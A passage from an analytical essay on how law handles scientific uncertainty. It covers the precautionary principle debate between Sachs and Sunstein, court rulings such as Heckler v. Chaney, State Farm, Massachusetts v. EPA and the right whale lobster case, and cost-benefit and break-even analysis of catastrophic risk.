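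The best argument for making companies prove safety is that the burden of proof affects how much evidence anyone collects, whereas the threshold formula treats the amount of evidence as fixed. This argument works even for people who are not especially cautious. The European Union adopted this reasoning in REACH, its 2006 chemicals law, under the slogan "No Data, No Market". Companies must supply basic toxicity data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of ten tons or more. In the previous thirty years, by Sachs's count, European regulators had required risk assessments for only 70 of more than 30,000 chemicals produced in quantities above one ton.

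A company that wants to sell its product also wants the tests to go well, so someone else has to decide which tests count and check the results, as the FDA does with clinical trials. Sachs accepts that even extensive studies may not reveal what low doses of a chemical do, which is the same problem the EPA has with arsenic. The 2016 amendments let the EPA order tests for several purposes, including the review of a new chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous.

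### Does the strong precautionary principle forbid everything?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Its weak versions say only that uncertainty does not justify inaction. For example, the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify who must prove safety or danger.

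The strong precautionary principle does assign the burden of proof. In Sachs's version, the government should presume that a product or activity needs regulation if it poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and whoever wants to go ahead must overcome that presumption. He adapted this from the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued in 1998 and which covered any threat of harm. Sachs added "serious" because he thinks precautions are too expensive to use against trivial dangers.

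In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein called the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including inaction, carries risks, and the principle therefore forbids them all. This is a different objection from saying that it leads to too much regulation. For example, a government that refuses to build nuclear power plants will probably burn more coal, which harms people's lungs and warms the climate. If regulators must avoid any step that may cause serious harm, they can neither allow the plants nor ban them. Similarly, strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from people who need them.

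*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), a shorter article published shortly before, applies the same reasoning to arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have been causing more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But the spending can also cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million. By those estimates, a rule costing $200 million a year would cause between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein did not endorse any of these figures, and he acknowledged that the link between regulatory costs and deaths was disputed. His argument required only that the link be possible, because a principle that forbids possible harm would then forbid both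 the strict limit and the lax one.

Sunstein argues that many people think the precautionary principle gives them guidance because they see only some of the risks. Someone who looks only at the dangers of nuclear power, for example, will find the principle clear. In his account, people mind losses more than missed gains, so the harm from a new drug bothers them more than the harm from not having it. They also tend to think that nature is benign and that danger comes from human inventions. They worry about hazards that come easily to mind without asking how probable these are, and they overlook the side effects of regulation.

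Sachs replies first that Sunstein attacked an extreme version of the principle. Sunstein took the strong principle to require regulation of any "possible risk" that met a "minimal" threshold of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs would require credible evidence of a serious threat. He would let the legislature decide what the company has to prove, which might be only that its product's benefits outweigh the harm. Until the company proves it, the restriction could be a warning label instead of a ban. Sachs's version is more reasonable, but it doesn't remove the paralysis, because nuclear power and coal can both pose serious threats.

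His reply about medical licences is better. Licensing keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also reduces the number of doctors, so some patients go without care. Sachs cites a federal estimate that 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, which needed 16,643 more primary care doctors. Lives are at stake either way, yet all fifty states require a licence. Nobody thinks the legislatures were paralysed, or that letting everyone practise would have been just as precautionary.

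Sachs is right that a rebuttable presumption against one activity is not paralysing. For example, a rule that people must prove their competence before practising medicine is easy to follow, whatever its side effects. The presumption would be paralysing only if it applied to everything, including the rule that imposes it. Sachs instead says that the principle suits only some kinds of hazard and that legislatures should choose which.

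But this concedes a good deal to Sunstein, because someone still has to decide which activity needs permission, and the principle can't settle that. The states presumably thought that untrained surgeons would do more harm than a shortage of trained ones, which is a comparison of M with F, even if nobody put figures on it. If a legislature puts the burden on new nuclear plants and leaves existing coal plants alone, it has favoured coal and should have a reason. In Sachs's own example, the negotiators of the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants banned the insecticide DDT but let countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. They reached this sensible compromise by looking at the risks on both sides, as Sunstein recommends.

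Sachs is more persuasive about the cases in which nobody can do the weighing properly. When Congress sets up a system for 84,000 chemicals, it can't know which ones the agency will later restrict, let alone what each decision will cost. It has to choose some default anyway, and demanding a full analysis first would leave the existing one in place. He suggests that a presumption against the product makes most sense where the harm would be widespread or would appear only decades later, because lawsuits afterwards would do little good. He also points out that the United States has built the world's most innovative drug industry while requiring approval before sale. That is good evidence that such a system need not stop innovation, though it doesn't show how many patients died waiting for drugs that arrived late.

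### What if nobody can prove safety either?

A party can rebut a presumption only if it can get the evidence to do so. Suppose a company must show that the chance of disaster each time someone uses its product is below 1%. About 300 independent trials without a disaster would be fairly strong evidence, because a product with a 1% chance of disaster would get through that many only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To show that the chance is below one in a million, the company would need about three million such trials. The trials must also resemble real use. Drug companies can often run enough realistic trials to measure common side effects, but a company that wants to bury nuclear waste for 100,000 years can't run even one full trial.

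When a hazard's risk cannot be quantified, a rule that prohibits an activity until it is proved safe may amount to a ban. Sachs would avoid this by granting permits to companies that can show they meet set standards. A firm that wants to store hazardous waste, for instance, would have to meet standards for construction, monitoring, insurance and emergency plans. But the people who write the standards must judge whether meeting them makes the site safe enough, and they may know no more about that than the company does. A licensing system for frontier AI would have the same difficulty.

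### Right whales and lobster traps

Congress can put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The D.C. Circuit has ruled that an agency could not do much the same thing without authority from Congress.

The case concerned the North Atlantic right whale, whose population fell from nearly 500 in 2011 to an official estimate of 368 in 2022. Many die after getting tangled in fishing gear. Before it licenses a fishery in federal waters, the National Marine Fisheries Service must write an opinion, using the best available data, on whether the fishery is "not likely" to jeopardize an endangered species.

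Between 2010 and 2018, the Fisheries Service could trace only two whale deaths or serious injuries from entanglement to the United States. In most cases it couldn't tell which country the gear came from, and it believed that most whale deaths went unrecorded. It therefore assigned half of the unexplained and unrecorded deaths to American fisheries and concluded that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries were killing about 46 whales a decade. Where the evidence allowed several values, it generally chose a value that implied more danger to the whales. It cited a 1979 congressional report that referred to giving "the benefit of the doubt to the species". It avoided shutting the fisheries down by planning to cut entanglements nearly to zero by 2030. The first stage would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

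The lobstermen sued and won. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that "likely" means more likely than not, and that the statute calls for the best available data, not the most pessimistic. The 1979 report could not create a presumption because Congress had not enacted it. He reasoned that when Congress wants precaution, "it says so", as it did when it told the EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". He quoted Sunstein's 2003 article and repeated its main point, that there are worst cases on all sides. If the new fishing gear failed, the government might have to close the fisheries for good, and thousands of people could lose their jobs.

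The Fisheries Service had admitted that its model was "very likely" to overstate the chance that the whales would decline, which didn't help its case. The court might well have upheld the estimate of an agency that chose middling values and explained why. Ginsburg left open whether it was reasonable to assign half of the deaths to American fisheries, and he said that courts should defer to the agency's predictions when it makes them without a presumption. *Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, argues that the ruling goes against what Congress said in 1979 and stops the agency from using predictive models. It has a point about the history, but the second complaint seems exaggerated, since the court objected to the bias in the predictions and not to the use of predictions.

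Ginsburg also considered deep uncertainty, which he called "brute uncertainty", citing Knight. He thought it would be rare. If it occurred, the agency would have to disregard the effect, because its own regulations counted only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". Fishing would therefore continue. This is the opposite of the strong precautionary principle, and it is not obvious that the statute requires it. The statute requires agencies to ensure that their actions are "not likely" to jeopardize a species. An agency that knows nothing about the probability can't show that jeopardy is likely, but it has hardly ensured that jeopardy is unlikely. The court resolved this by presuming no jeopardy. The requirement to disregard unknown effects has a weaker basis than the rest of the opinion, because it depends on regulations that the agency can rewrite.

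The ruling had little immediate effect. The court threw out the agency's opinion on the two fisheries but left the first set of fishing restrictions in force while the agency reconsidered them. Congress had already declared those restrictions sufficient until the end of 2028.

The reasoning could matter in cases that have nothing to do with whales. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle* reads the decision as a general rule that agencies may not presume harm from uncertain effects unless a statute expressly allows it. The court did not need a rule that broad to decide a case about the word "likely". An agency whose statute covers anything that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, as parts of the Clean Air Act have done since 1977, could argue that Congress has already told it to be cautious. Sachs would probably agree with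 Ginsburg that the choice belongs to Congress, since he too thinks shifting the burden of proof usually requires legislation. The decision binds the federal trial court in Washington, where many challenges to agencies begin, but other appeals courts are free to disagree.

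## May an agency refuse to act, or undo a rule, because the science is uncertain?

In the lobster case, Judge Ginsburg thought an agency should disregard an effect it knows nothing about, so the fishing would go on. Officials who dislike a rule, or don't want to write one, can also argue that the science is too uncertain. Whether a court accepts this argument depends heavily on the type of decision. Judges rarely review a decision not to enforce an existing law. They do review a refusal to write a new rule, though gently, and they review the repeal of a rule by the same test as its adoption.

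### Declining to enforce

The main authority on enforcement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas complained to the FDA that nobody had tested the states' execution drugs for that purpose, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, and he said it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. A federal appeals court found the decision irrational, but the Supreme Court held that judges should not have reviewed the refusal at all.

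Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where to spend its money and staff. He added that an agency does not coerce anyone when it declines to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. He concluded that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, unless Congress has set guidelines for using the enforcement power. He left open whether courts can review a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, or a policy of not enforcing that is so extreme it amounts to abdication.

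Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, but he would have let courts review such refusals and defer to any sensible choice of priorities. His approach would have placed little burden on agencies. It would also have let courts correct an agency that ignored a grave hazard for a bad reason, which Rehnquist's presumption may not. Inaction coerces nobody, but this mostly benefits the manufacturer and does little for the people exposed to the product.

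Where companies may sell a product until an agency acts against it, *Heckler* makes the agency's inaction hard to challenge, because an agency that doubts the product is dangerous usually doesn't have to show a court that its doubts are reasonable. But the case concerned only enforcement, and the Court said in a footnote that it was not addressing refusals to begin making a rule.

### Repealing the seatbelt rule

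In 1977 the Department of Transportation decided to require airbags or automatic seatbelts in all new cars by the 1984 model year. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. It expected manufacturers to put airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99%, most of which people could detach and leave off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), now under a new president, repealed the requirement. It said it could no longer reliably predict that many more people would wear belts, and so could not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

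The Supreme Court set the repeal aside in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Manufacturers had argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a decision not to regulate. Justice Byron White disagreed, because a repeal changes settled policy and the agency has to explain the change. All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also faulted it for not considering the effect of inertia on belt use. An automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, stays on unless someone undoes it, so use should increase, at least among people who already wear belts now and then.

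White accepted that an agency may revoke a safety standard because of serious uncertainties, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, if the record supports the decision and the explanation is reasonable. But the agency could not "merely recite" the words "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain what evidence it had, how that evidence led to its choice, and generally why it was repealing the rule before looking for more. NHTSA's doubt about detachable belts gave it no reason to reject airbags, which work whether or not people wear seat belts.

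### Refusing to regulate greenhouse gases

In October 1999, 19 organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the agency refused in August 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over gases that change the climate. It added that, even with that authority, it would be unwise to act while so much about climate change remained uncertain.

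Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) they won 5–4. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that courts may review an agency's refusal to make a rule, but that this review should be extremely limited and highly deferential. He distinguished *Heckler* because such refusals are less frequent than decisions not to enforce, they more often depend on questions of law, and agencies must explain them publicly.

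He then held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the act, which requires the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions that, in its administrator's judgment, contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to such pollution, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. If the uncertainty was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned judgment, the agency had to say so, but a preference for waiting because of "some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant.

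Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that nothing in the act obliges the administrator to reach a judgment whenever someone files a petition. He also thought the EPA had already said the science was too uncertain when it quoted a National Research Council report at length. His first point is fair, since the text sets no deadline for the judgment. His second is weaker because the report, while stressing uncertainty about how much of the warming was natural and how fast it would proceed, also said that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activity and causing temperatures to rise.

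Stevens's test fits the distinction between bounded and deep uncertainty fairly well. An agency that knows only that warming will fall within a range can still judge whether the whole range is dangerous. If it cannot assign any probabilities, it can more plausibly claim that it is unable to judge, although a statute based on what it may "reasonably" anticipate does not obviously require probabilities.

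Agencies have easier ways to avoid a decision. In *WildEarth Guardians v. EPA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let the EPA decline to start regulating emissions from coal mines on the grounds that it had limited money and more pressing work. An agency can also leave a petition unanswered, as the EPA did for almost four years with the one that led to *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Courts can order an agency to respond if the delay is unreasonable, but they do so sparingly. Challengers must also show an injury of their own. A company facing a costly rule can easily do that, but people who fear a disaster that has not happened often cannot. Massachusetts could because it was already losing coastal land to rising seas.

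### Assuming that buried waste never leaks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled uncertainty differently, by setting its estimate of long-term releases from nuclear waste to zero. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a reactor, but doesn't forbid them to go ahead. To avoid debating nuclear waste again for each reactor, the Commission adopted a standard table of the effects of producing nuclear fuel and disposing of it. The table assumed that waste would release nothing once workers had buried it and sealed the site, although no such site existed.

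The D.C. Circuit struck the table down because the table kept uncertainty about leaks from influencing any licence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), decided eighteen days before *State Farm*, and told judges to be most deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor still examined the Commission's use of the zero. The Commission had openly discussed the chance of a leak, and it used the assumption only for the limited purpose of evaluating individual reactors. She also treated the zero as one optimistic figure in a table that was cautious overall, since other figures were deliberately pessimistic. For example, the table assumed that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed.

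Her reasoning makes *Baltimore Gas* easier to reconcile with *State Farm* than the results suggest. The Commission had described what it didn't know and allowed for possible error elsewhere in the calculation, while NHTSA had done neither. Still, overstating the gases that escape in the early years does not really compensate for a leak 50,000 years later, and the Court let the Commission treat an unknown quantity as zero.

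After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Commission went further and refused to consider terrorist attacks in its environmental studies. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of its licences, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public study was the wrong place to discuss security. In *Uncertainty*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2012) says the Commission apparently believed that a problem is insignificant unless someone can quantify it precisely, and he calls a policy of ignoring all harms that cannot be quantified this way "literally a recipe for disaster".

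The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed with the critics in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a dispute over a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. The court noted that the Commission had ordered a full review of security at nuclear plants, which made little sense if the risk of attack was insignificant. If the risk was significant, the Commission had to examine it, even if it could not quantify it precisely. The court reasoned that the Commission could describe the possible damage without knowing how likely an attack was.

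In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit declined to follow this decision. New Jersey wanted the Commission to study the risk of an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence. The judges held that renewing a licence does not cause an attack in the sense NEPA requires, because terrorists would have to intervene and the Commission does not control the airspace. They added that the Commission had already studied sabotage in general terms and concluded that the damage would be no worse than that from a severe accident.

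The two courts mostly disagreed about causation. The Ninth Circuit held that an agency may not leave out a harm merely because nobody can quantify it. That seems right, and the Third Circuit never held otherwise. The Ninth Circuit's decision required rather little of the Commission, whose staff wrote a supplementary study, found no significant impact, and left the licence in place.

### When the reasons run out

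Some agencies have to decide even when they can't find out what they need to know. Weisbach gives the example of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which must certify that the country's ageing nuclear weapons still work. The United States has not tested one since 1992, and even the best simulations leave much uncertain. If a court demanded solid proof either way, the agency could not provide it.

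Vermeule developed this argument in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). He distinguishes first-order reasons, which favour one option over another, from second-order reasons, which favour making some choice now. A hiker who reaches an unmarked fork at dusk may have no reason to prefer the left path, but she has a good reason to pick one and keep walking. Similarly, an agency may face a deadline with evidence that favours neither option. Vermeule thinks the agency could then rationally toss a coin, and that a court should uphold the result. The court may still ask whether the agency looked for the information that was worth having, but it should usually accept the agency's view of when more research is not worth doing.

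This also has a practical advantage. If judges demand a first-order reason where none exists, agencies will invent one, and courts will end up rewarding whoever sounds most certain about something unknown.

The flat-tailed horned lizard is Vermeule's best-known example, but it supports his argument less well than it first appears. The Fish and Wildlife Service claimed, based on ambiguous studies, that the lizard was persisting across most of its remaining range. It did not tell the court that it was making an unavoidable guess. The Ninth Circuit replied that when the science on population is so unclear, a lack of evidence of decline is not evidence of persistence, which seems right. The Service would have had a better case if it had admitted that nobody could count the lizards and explained why, under the Endangered Species Act, an unproved danger should leave a species off the list. Vermeule's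 objection would be strong against a court that rejected that explanation, because a decision to list the lizard would have been no better supported.

The Service withdrew the proposed listing again in 2011, after reviewing newer survey data. Some of the ignorance was therefore temporary. This supports Vermeule's view that courts should ask about research, but it is also a reason not to defer too readily when an agency says it has looked hard enough.

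Sunstein's argument would excuse too much if an agency could invoke it merely by calling the evidence uncertain. He grants that pure deep uncertainty is rare, so a court should first ask whether the agency really has no basis for choosing. *State Farm* would come out the same way under this approach, because NHTSA still had a basis for choosing. It had evidence about seat belts and had ignored airbags.

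An agency that cannot assign any probabilities may still have grounds for preferring one mistake to another. If the Service wrongly lists a lizard, it can take the lizard off the list later, at some cost to landowners in the meantime. If it wrongly leaves the lizard off, the species may die out. The statute's purpose may make the second mistake worse, which would give the agency a reason to list the lizard instead of choosing arbitrarily. After the lobster decision, however, the agency would have to find that preference in the statute's text.

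Officials who claim to be choosing arbitrarily may also choose the same way every time. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. If an agency resolves twenty such cases and industry wins them all, the agency is following a policy and should have to defend it, even if no single decision looks unreasonable. Vermeule's argument is strongest when an agency must choose and openly admits that it can't justify its choice on the evidence. The argument is much weaker when an agency refuses to act, because an agency that could wait has no deadline forcing it to guess.

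### Deference since 2024

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes but kept deference on science. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act still calls for deferential review of an agency's fact-finding and policy choices. He also accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

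Older decisions such as *Ethyl* and the benzene case tended to combine two questions that now need separate answers. Judges decide for themselves how much danger there must be before pollution "endangers" health, because that is a question about what the statute means. The agency still decides how likely a chemical is to cause cancer, subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency can therefore lose a case even when the court accepts all its science.

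*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) confirmed the second half of this. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of some 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit thought the study should have covered the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage in more detail. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail such studies need and which effects they cover, relying on *Baltimore Gas* for choices that involve scientific or predictive judgements. The decision also allows an agency to leave out the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate.

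The railway case probably makes the Third Circuit's view of terrorist attacks look stronger, because that view also depended on what an agency causes and controls. But the railway case was about NEPA, which only requires agencies to study harm. It did not relax the rule in *State Farm* that an agency must explain why it is abandoning a protection.

### The greenhouse-gas repeal

After losing in 2007, the EPA made the judgment it had avoided, finding in 2009 that six greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare and that vehicles contributed to the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's emissions of these gases in 2005 and about 23% of the country's own. The endangerment finding obliged the EPA to set emission standards for cars and trucks.

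On February 18, 2026, the EPA published its repeal of the greenhouse gas endangerment finding and all the standards that followed from it. When the agency proposed the repeal in the summer of 2025, one alternative ground was a new finding that the scientific record did not support the old one. That ground might have tested how far scientific doubt can justify undoing a rule, but the final text, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), drops it.

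The final rule relies mainly on legal arguments. The EPA now reads "air pollution" in the section on vehicles to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that do harm by warming the planet. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

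A further ground, futility, is partly scientific. The EPA calculated that eliminating every greenhouse-gas emission from American vehicles would leave the world in 2100 only about 0.037°C cooler, and the sea about 1.4 centimetres lower, than they would otherwise be. It called these effects trivial and noted that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. For the purposes of the rule, the EPA accepts the output of climate models and argues that the predicted benefit is too small to matter, so this ground does not rely on scientific uncertainty.

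The comparison with recent variation is not very informative, because a lasting change in the average affects every year, even if it is smaller than the swings between years. A small share of a very large harm can also still be large. One percent of a hypothetical $20 trillion in damage is $200 billion. The EPA could still argue that the standards' costs exceed their benefits, and it does put those costs in the trillions, but that is a different argument from futility.

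The EPA said in a footnote that it was not relying on either version of the Climate Working Group's dissenting scientific report "for any aspect of this final action", and it mentioned the concerns that commenters had raised. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked the group's five scientists to write the report. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* describes them as prominent climate sceptics. The group faced lawsuits and has since disbanded. During the public comment period, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine submitted their own 135-page assessment. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that the Academies found the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009.

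The EPA said that its administrator still had concerns about the 2009 science, but that resolving them would be "unnecessary and inappropriate" once the agency had concluded that it lacked authority. So the repeal is not a precedent for undoing a rule because the science is uncertain.

The EPA had good reason to avoid that argument. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its policy normally needs no better justification than it would for a new one, but it must explain itself in more detail when it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. The EPA would have had to give that explanation in opposition to the National Academies, relying on a report that critics and a former head of EPA research had attacked for the way the Energy Department produced it. A victory on the legal argument would also last longer than one on the science. A future administration could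 reverse a scientific finding by making another, but if the courts hold that the statute does not cover global warming, only Congress can change that. But after *Loper Bright*, judges owe no deference to the EPA's reading of the statute.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is the main obstacle. The EPA says the Court decided only that greenhouse gases are not categorically excluded from the term "air pollutant", and left open whether the agency could regulate them under the section on vehicles. That reading is strained, because the case was about a petition to regulate vehicles under that very section, and the Court told the EPA to decide whether the gases met the section's test for endangerment. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, adds that Congress has never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later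 laws. The EPA has a stronger argument in the Court's recent decisions on major questions, especially *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which blocked the agency's attempt to shift power stations away from coal.

Challengers have contested the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, and Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. In July 2026, Harvard EELP's page tracking the repeal listed no court ruling. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has also petitioned the EPA to reconsider, arguing that the calculations behind the futility argument were entirely new and that the public had no chance to comment on them. The EPA says that each of its main grounds is sufficient on its own, so the challengers have to defeat all of them. If they do, the EPA cannot defend the repeal in the same case by citing scientific doubts, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency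 gave when it issued it. The EPA would have to begin a new rulemaking, with the National Academies' assessment in the record.

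## Can cost-benefit analysis work without probabilities?

A federal agency usually has to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule even when it does not know how likely the harm is. Ronald Reagan imposed this duty by executive order in 1981, and later presidents have kept some version of it, mainly for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. An agency often has good figures for the costs but poor ones, or none, for the benefits.

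### How often the numbers are missing

*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) examined all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 through 2013. The agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two rules. For another 48, they had quantified some of the costs and some of the benefits. Among the remaining 56 rules, 36 had no figure for benefits, nine had none for costs and 11 had none for either. Costs are easier to quantify because they usually have a market price, such as the price of a new factory filter, while a benefit like a year without asthma has none.

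In 77 of the rules, agencies blamed missing data, weak models or similar problems. They claimed in only nine that nobody could quantify a benefit or cost even in principle. Some of the gaps look easy to fill. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security changed its visa rules to spare families long separations, but it put no value on this benefit because it didn't know how long applicants had been waiting abroad. It could probably have found out with a short survey. Other gaps come closer to deep uncertainty. When the same department limited the living organisms in ships' ballast water, it could not say how likely those organisms were to invade American waters, or how much damage they would do.

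Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, asked whether the missing benefits were large enough to matter. She studied the EPA because it has a reputation for doing cost-benefit analysis better than other agencies. She examined 45 of its 52 analyses of major rules from October 2002 to September 2015, excluding seven, most of which loosened regulation or came from two agencies jointly. In 36 of the 45 (80%), the EPA left out benefits that it called important, significant or substantial, although in nine of the 36 it hedged with words such as "potentially". For 13 of the 15 rules aimed at hazardous air pollutants, the EPA put no value on reducing those pollutants. Any benefits it did count for these rules came almost entirely from reducing fine particles, which the same equipment also catches.

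Sinden relies on the EPA's own descriptions, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to call its missing benefits important. But she found that the nine analyses that did not call them important still left out whole categories of harm, so the problem is probably not just the EPA's wording.

More recently, 11 of 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023 had a dollar estimate for only costs or only benefits. The *FY23 Benefit Cost Report* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, lists ten rules with costs only, one with benefits only and 19 with both, though even those 19 may have left out some benefits. The 30 exclude rules that mainly move federal money around, such as Medicare payments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 36.7% of the 30 "did not quantify either costs or benefits", which here means that they lacked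 one of the two estimates, not both. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why we need a regulatory budget* describes the 2023 edition of the OMB report as the newest available.

A rule can look absurd when some of its benefits are not quantified. In 2011 the EPA limited mercury from power stations at a cost of $9.6 billion a year and valued the benefits of reducing mercury at about $5 million. That figure covered only the IQ that children lose when their mothers eat freshwater fish caught for recreation, and left out fish from shops, heart disease and wildlife. A 2005 study by Glenn Rice and James Hammitt, which Sinden cites, valued the heart benefits of cutting such emissions at $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year, about 17 times its estimate for IQ.

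In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had refused to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". Masur and Posner think the rule failed because of the missing figures. Their absence certainly hurt the EPA's case, but it was not the legal ground for the decision, and the agency had estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, again mostly from fine particles.

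The economist Robert Hahn has proposed counting unquantified benefits as zero, and he did so for dozens of rules in a set of 136. He argued that any other number would be arbitrary and that using zero gives agencies a reason to find better data. But one of these rules required oil tankers to have double hulls, and it is hard to believe that this prevented no spills. Masur and Posner reply that zero is also an estimate, and usually a worse one than an informed guess. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), one of the few rulings of this kind, when it held that the agency had acted arbitrarily by putting no dollar value on lower greenhouse-gas emissions.

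### Break-even analysis

Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. The agency calculates how large that benefit would have to be for the rule's total benefits to equal its costs, and then judges whether the benefit is likely to be that large.

Sunstein, who supports the method, gives the example of a clean-water rule that costs $200 million. If it improves only 20 small lakes and rivers, the benefit must average $10 million each, which seems unlikely if few people use them. If it improves 200,000 busy ones, $1,000 each is enough. He also suggests looking for upper and lower limits on a rule's benefits. Suppose a rule would save 100 people from partial paralysis, and nobody knows what that is worth. Agencies value preventing a death at about $9 million, and partial paralysis is presumably less bad than death, so the benefit is at most $900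 million. If the rule costs more than that and has no other benefits, it fails. If it costs less, the agency still needs a lower limit to show that the rule passes.

The method therefore works well under bounded uncertainty if the whole range of possible benefits lies above or below the cost. A rule that costs $300 million passes if its benefits are somewhere between $400 million and $6 billion, even if nobody knows where. If they are between $50 million and $6 billion, the calculation doesn't settle whether the rule passes.

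Break-even analysis can also show which fact an agency needs. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior tightened its safety rules for deepwater drilling. It counted one catastrophic spill in 4,123 wells but did not estimate how far the new measures would reduce that rate, or what preventing a spill was worth. By early 2013 the disaster had cost BP $42.2 billion. Dividing that by 4,123 gives an expected loss of about $10 million per well, so a safety measure costing $1 million per well would break even if it removed about a tenth of the risk. Engineers can sensibly argue about whether a better valve would do that. The spill rate is the weak point in this calculation because it is based on a single spill.

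The arithmetic becomes much less helpful when the harm is human extinction. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, cites a minimum estimate of what extinction would cost: $600 trillion. It comes from Richard Posner, a federal judge and the father of Eric Posner. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and its only benefit is to make extinction less likely. It breaks even if it lowers the probability by

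$10 billion / $600 trillion = 1/60,000.

This result is uncomfortable because nobody could tell whether the rule had achieved the reduction. No experiment or historical record would show a fall in the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9983%. Supporters of almost any $10 billion safety rule could claim a reduction that small, and opponents could claim just as confidently that the rule would raise the probability by the same amount, perhaps by driving dangerous work abroad.

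The value of preventing extinction is no more certain. Posner's $600 trillion is only $75,000 for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If an agency instead applied its $9 million figure to everyone, the rule would break even at about 1 in 7 million, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the hazard. The calculation does make the danger somewhat harder to dismiss. An official who accepts Posner's figure but rejects the rule because its benefit is too small has to believe that it lowers the probability of extinction by less than 1 in 60,000, and she may have no evidence for that either.

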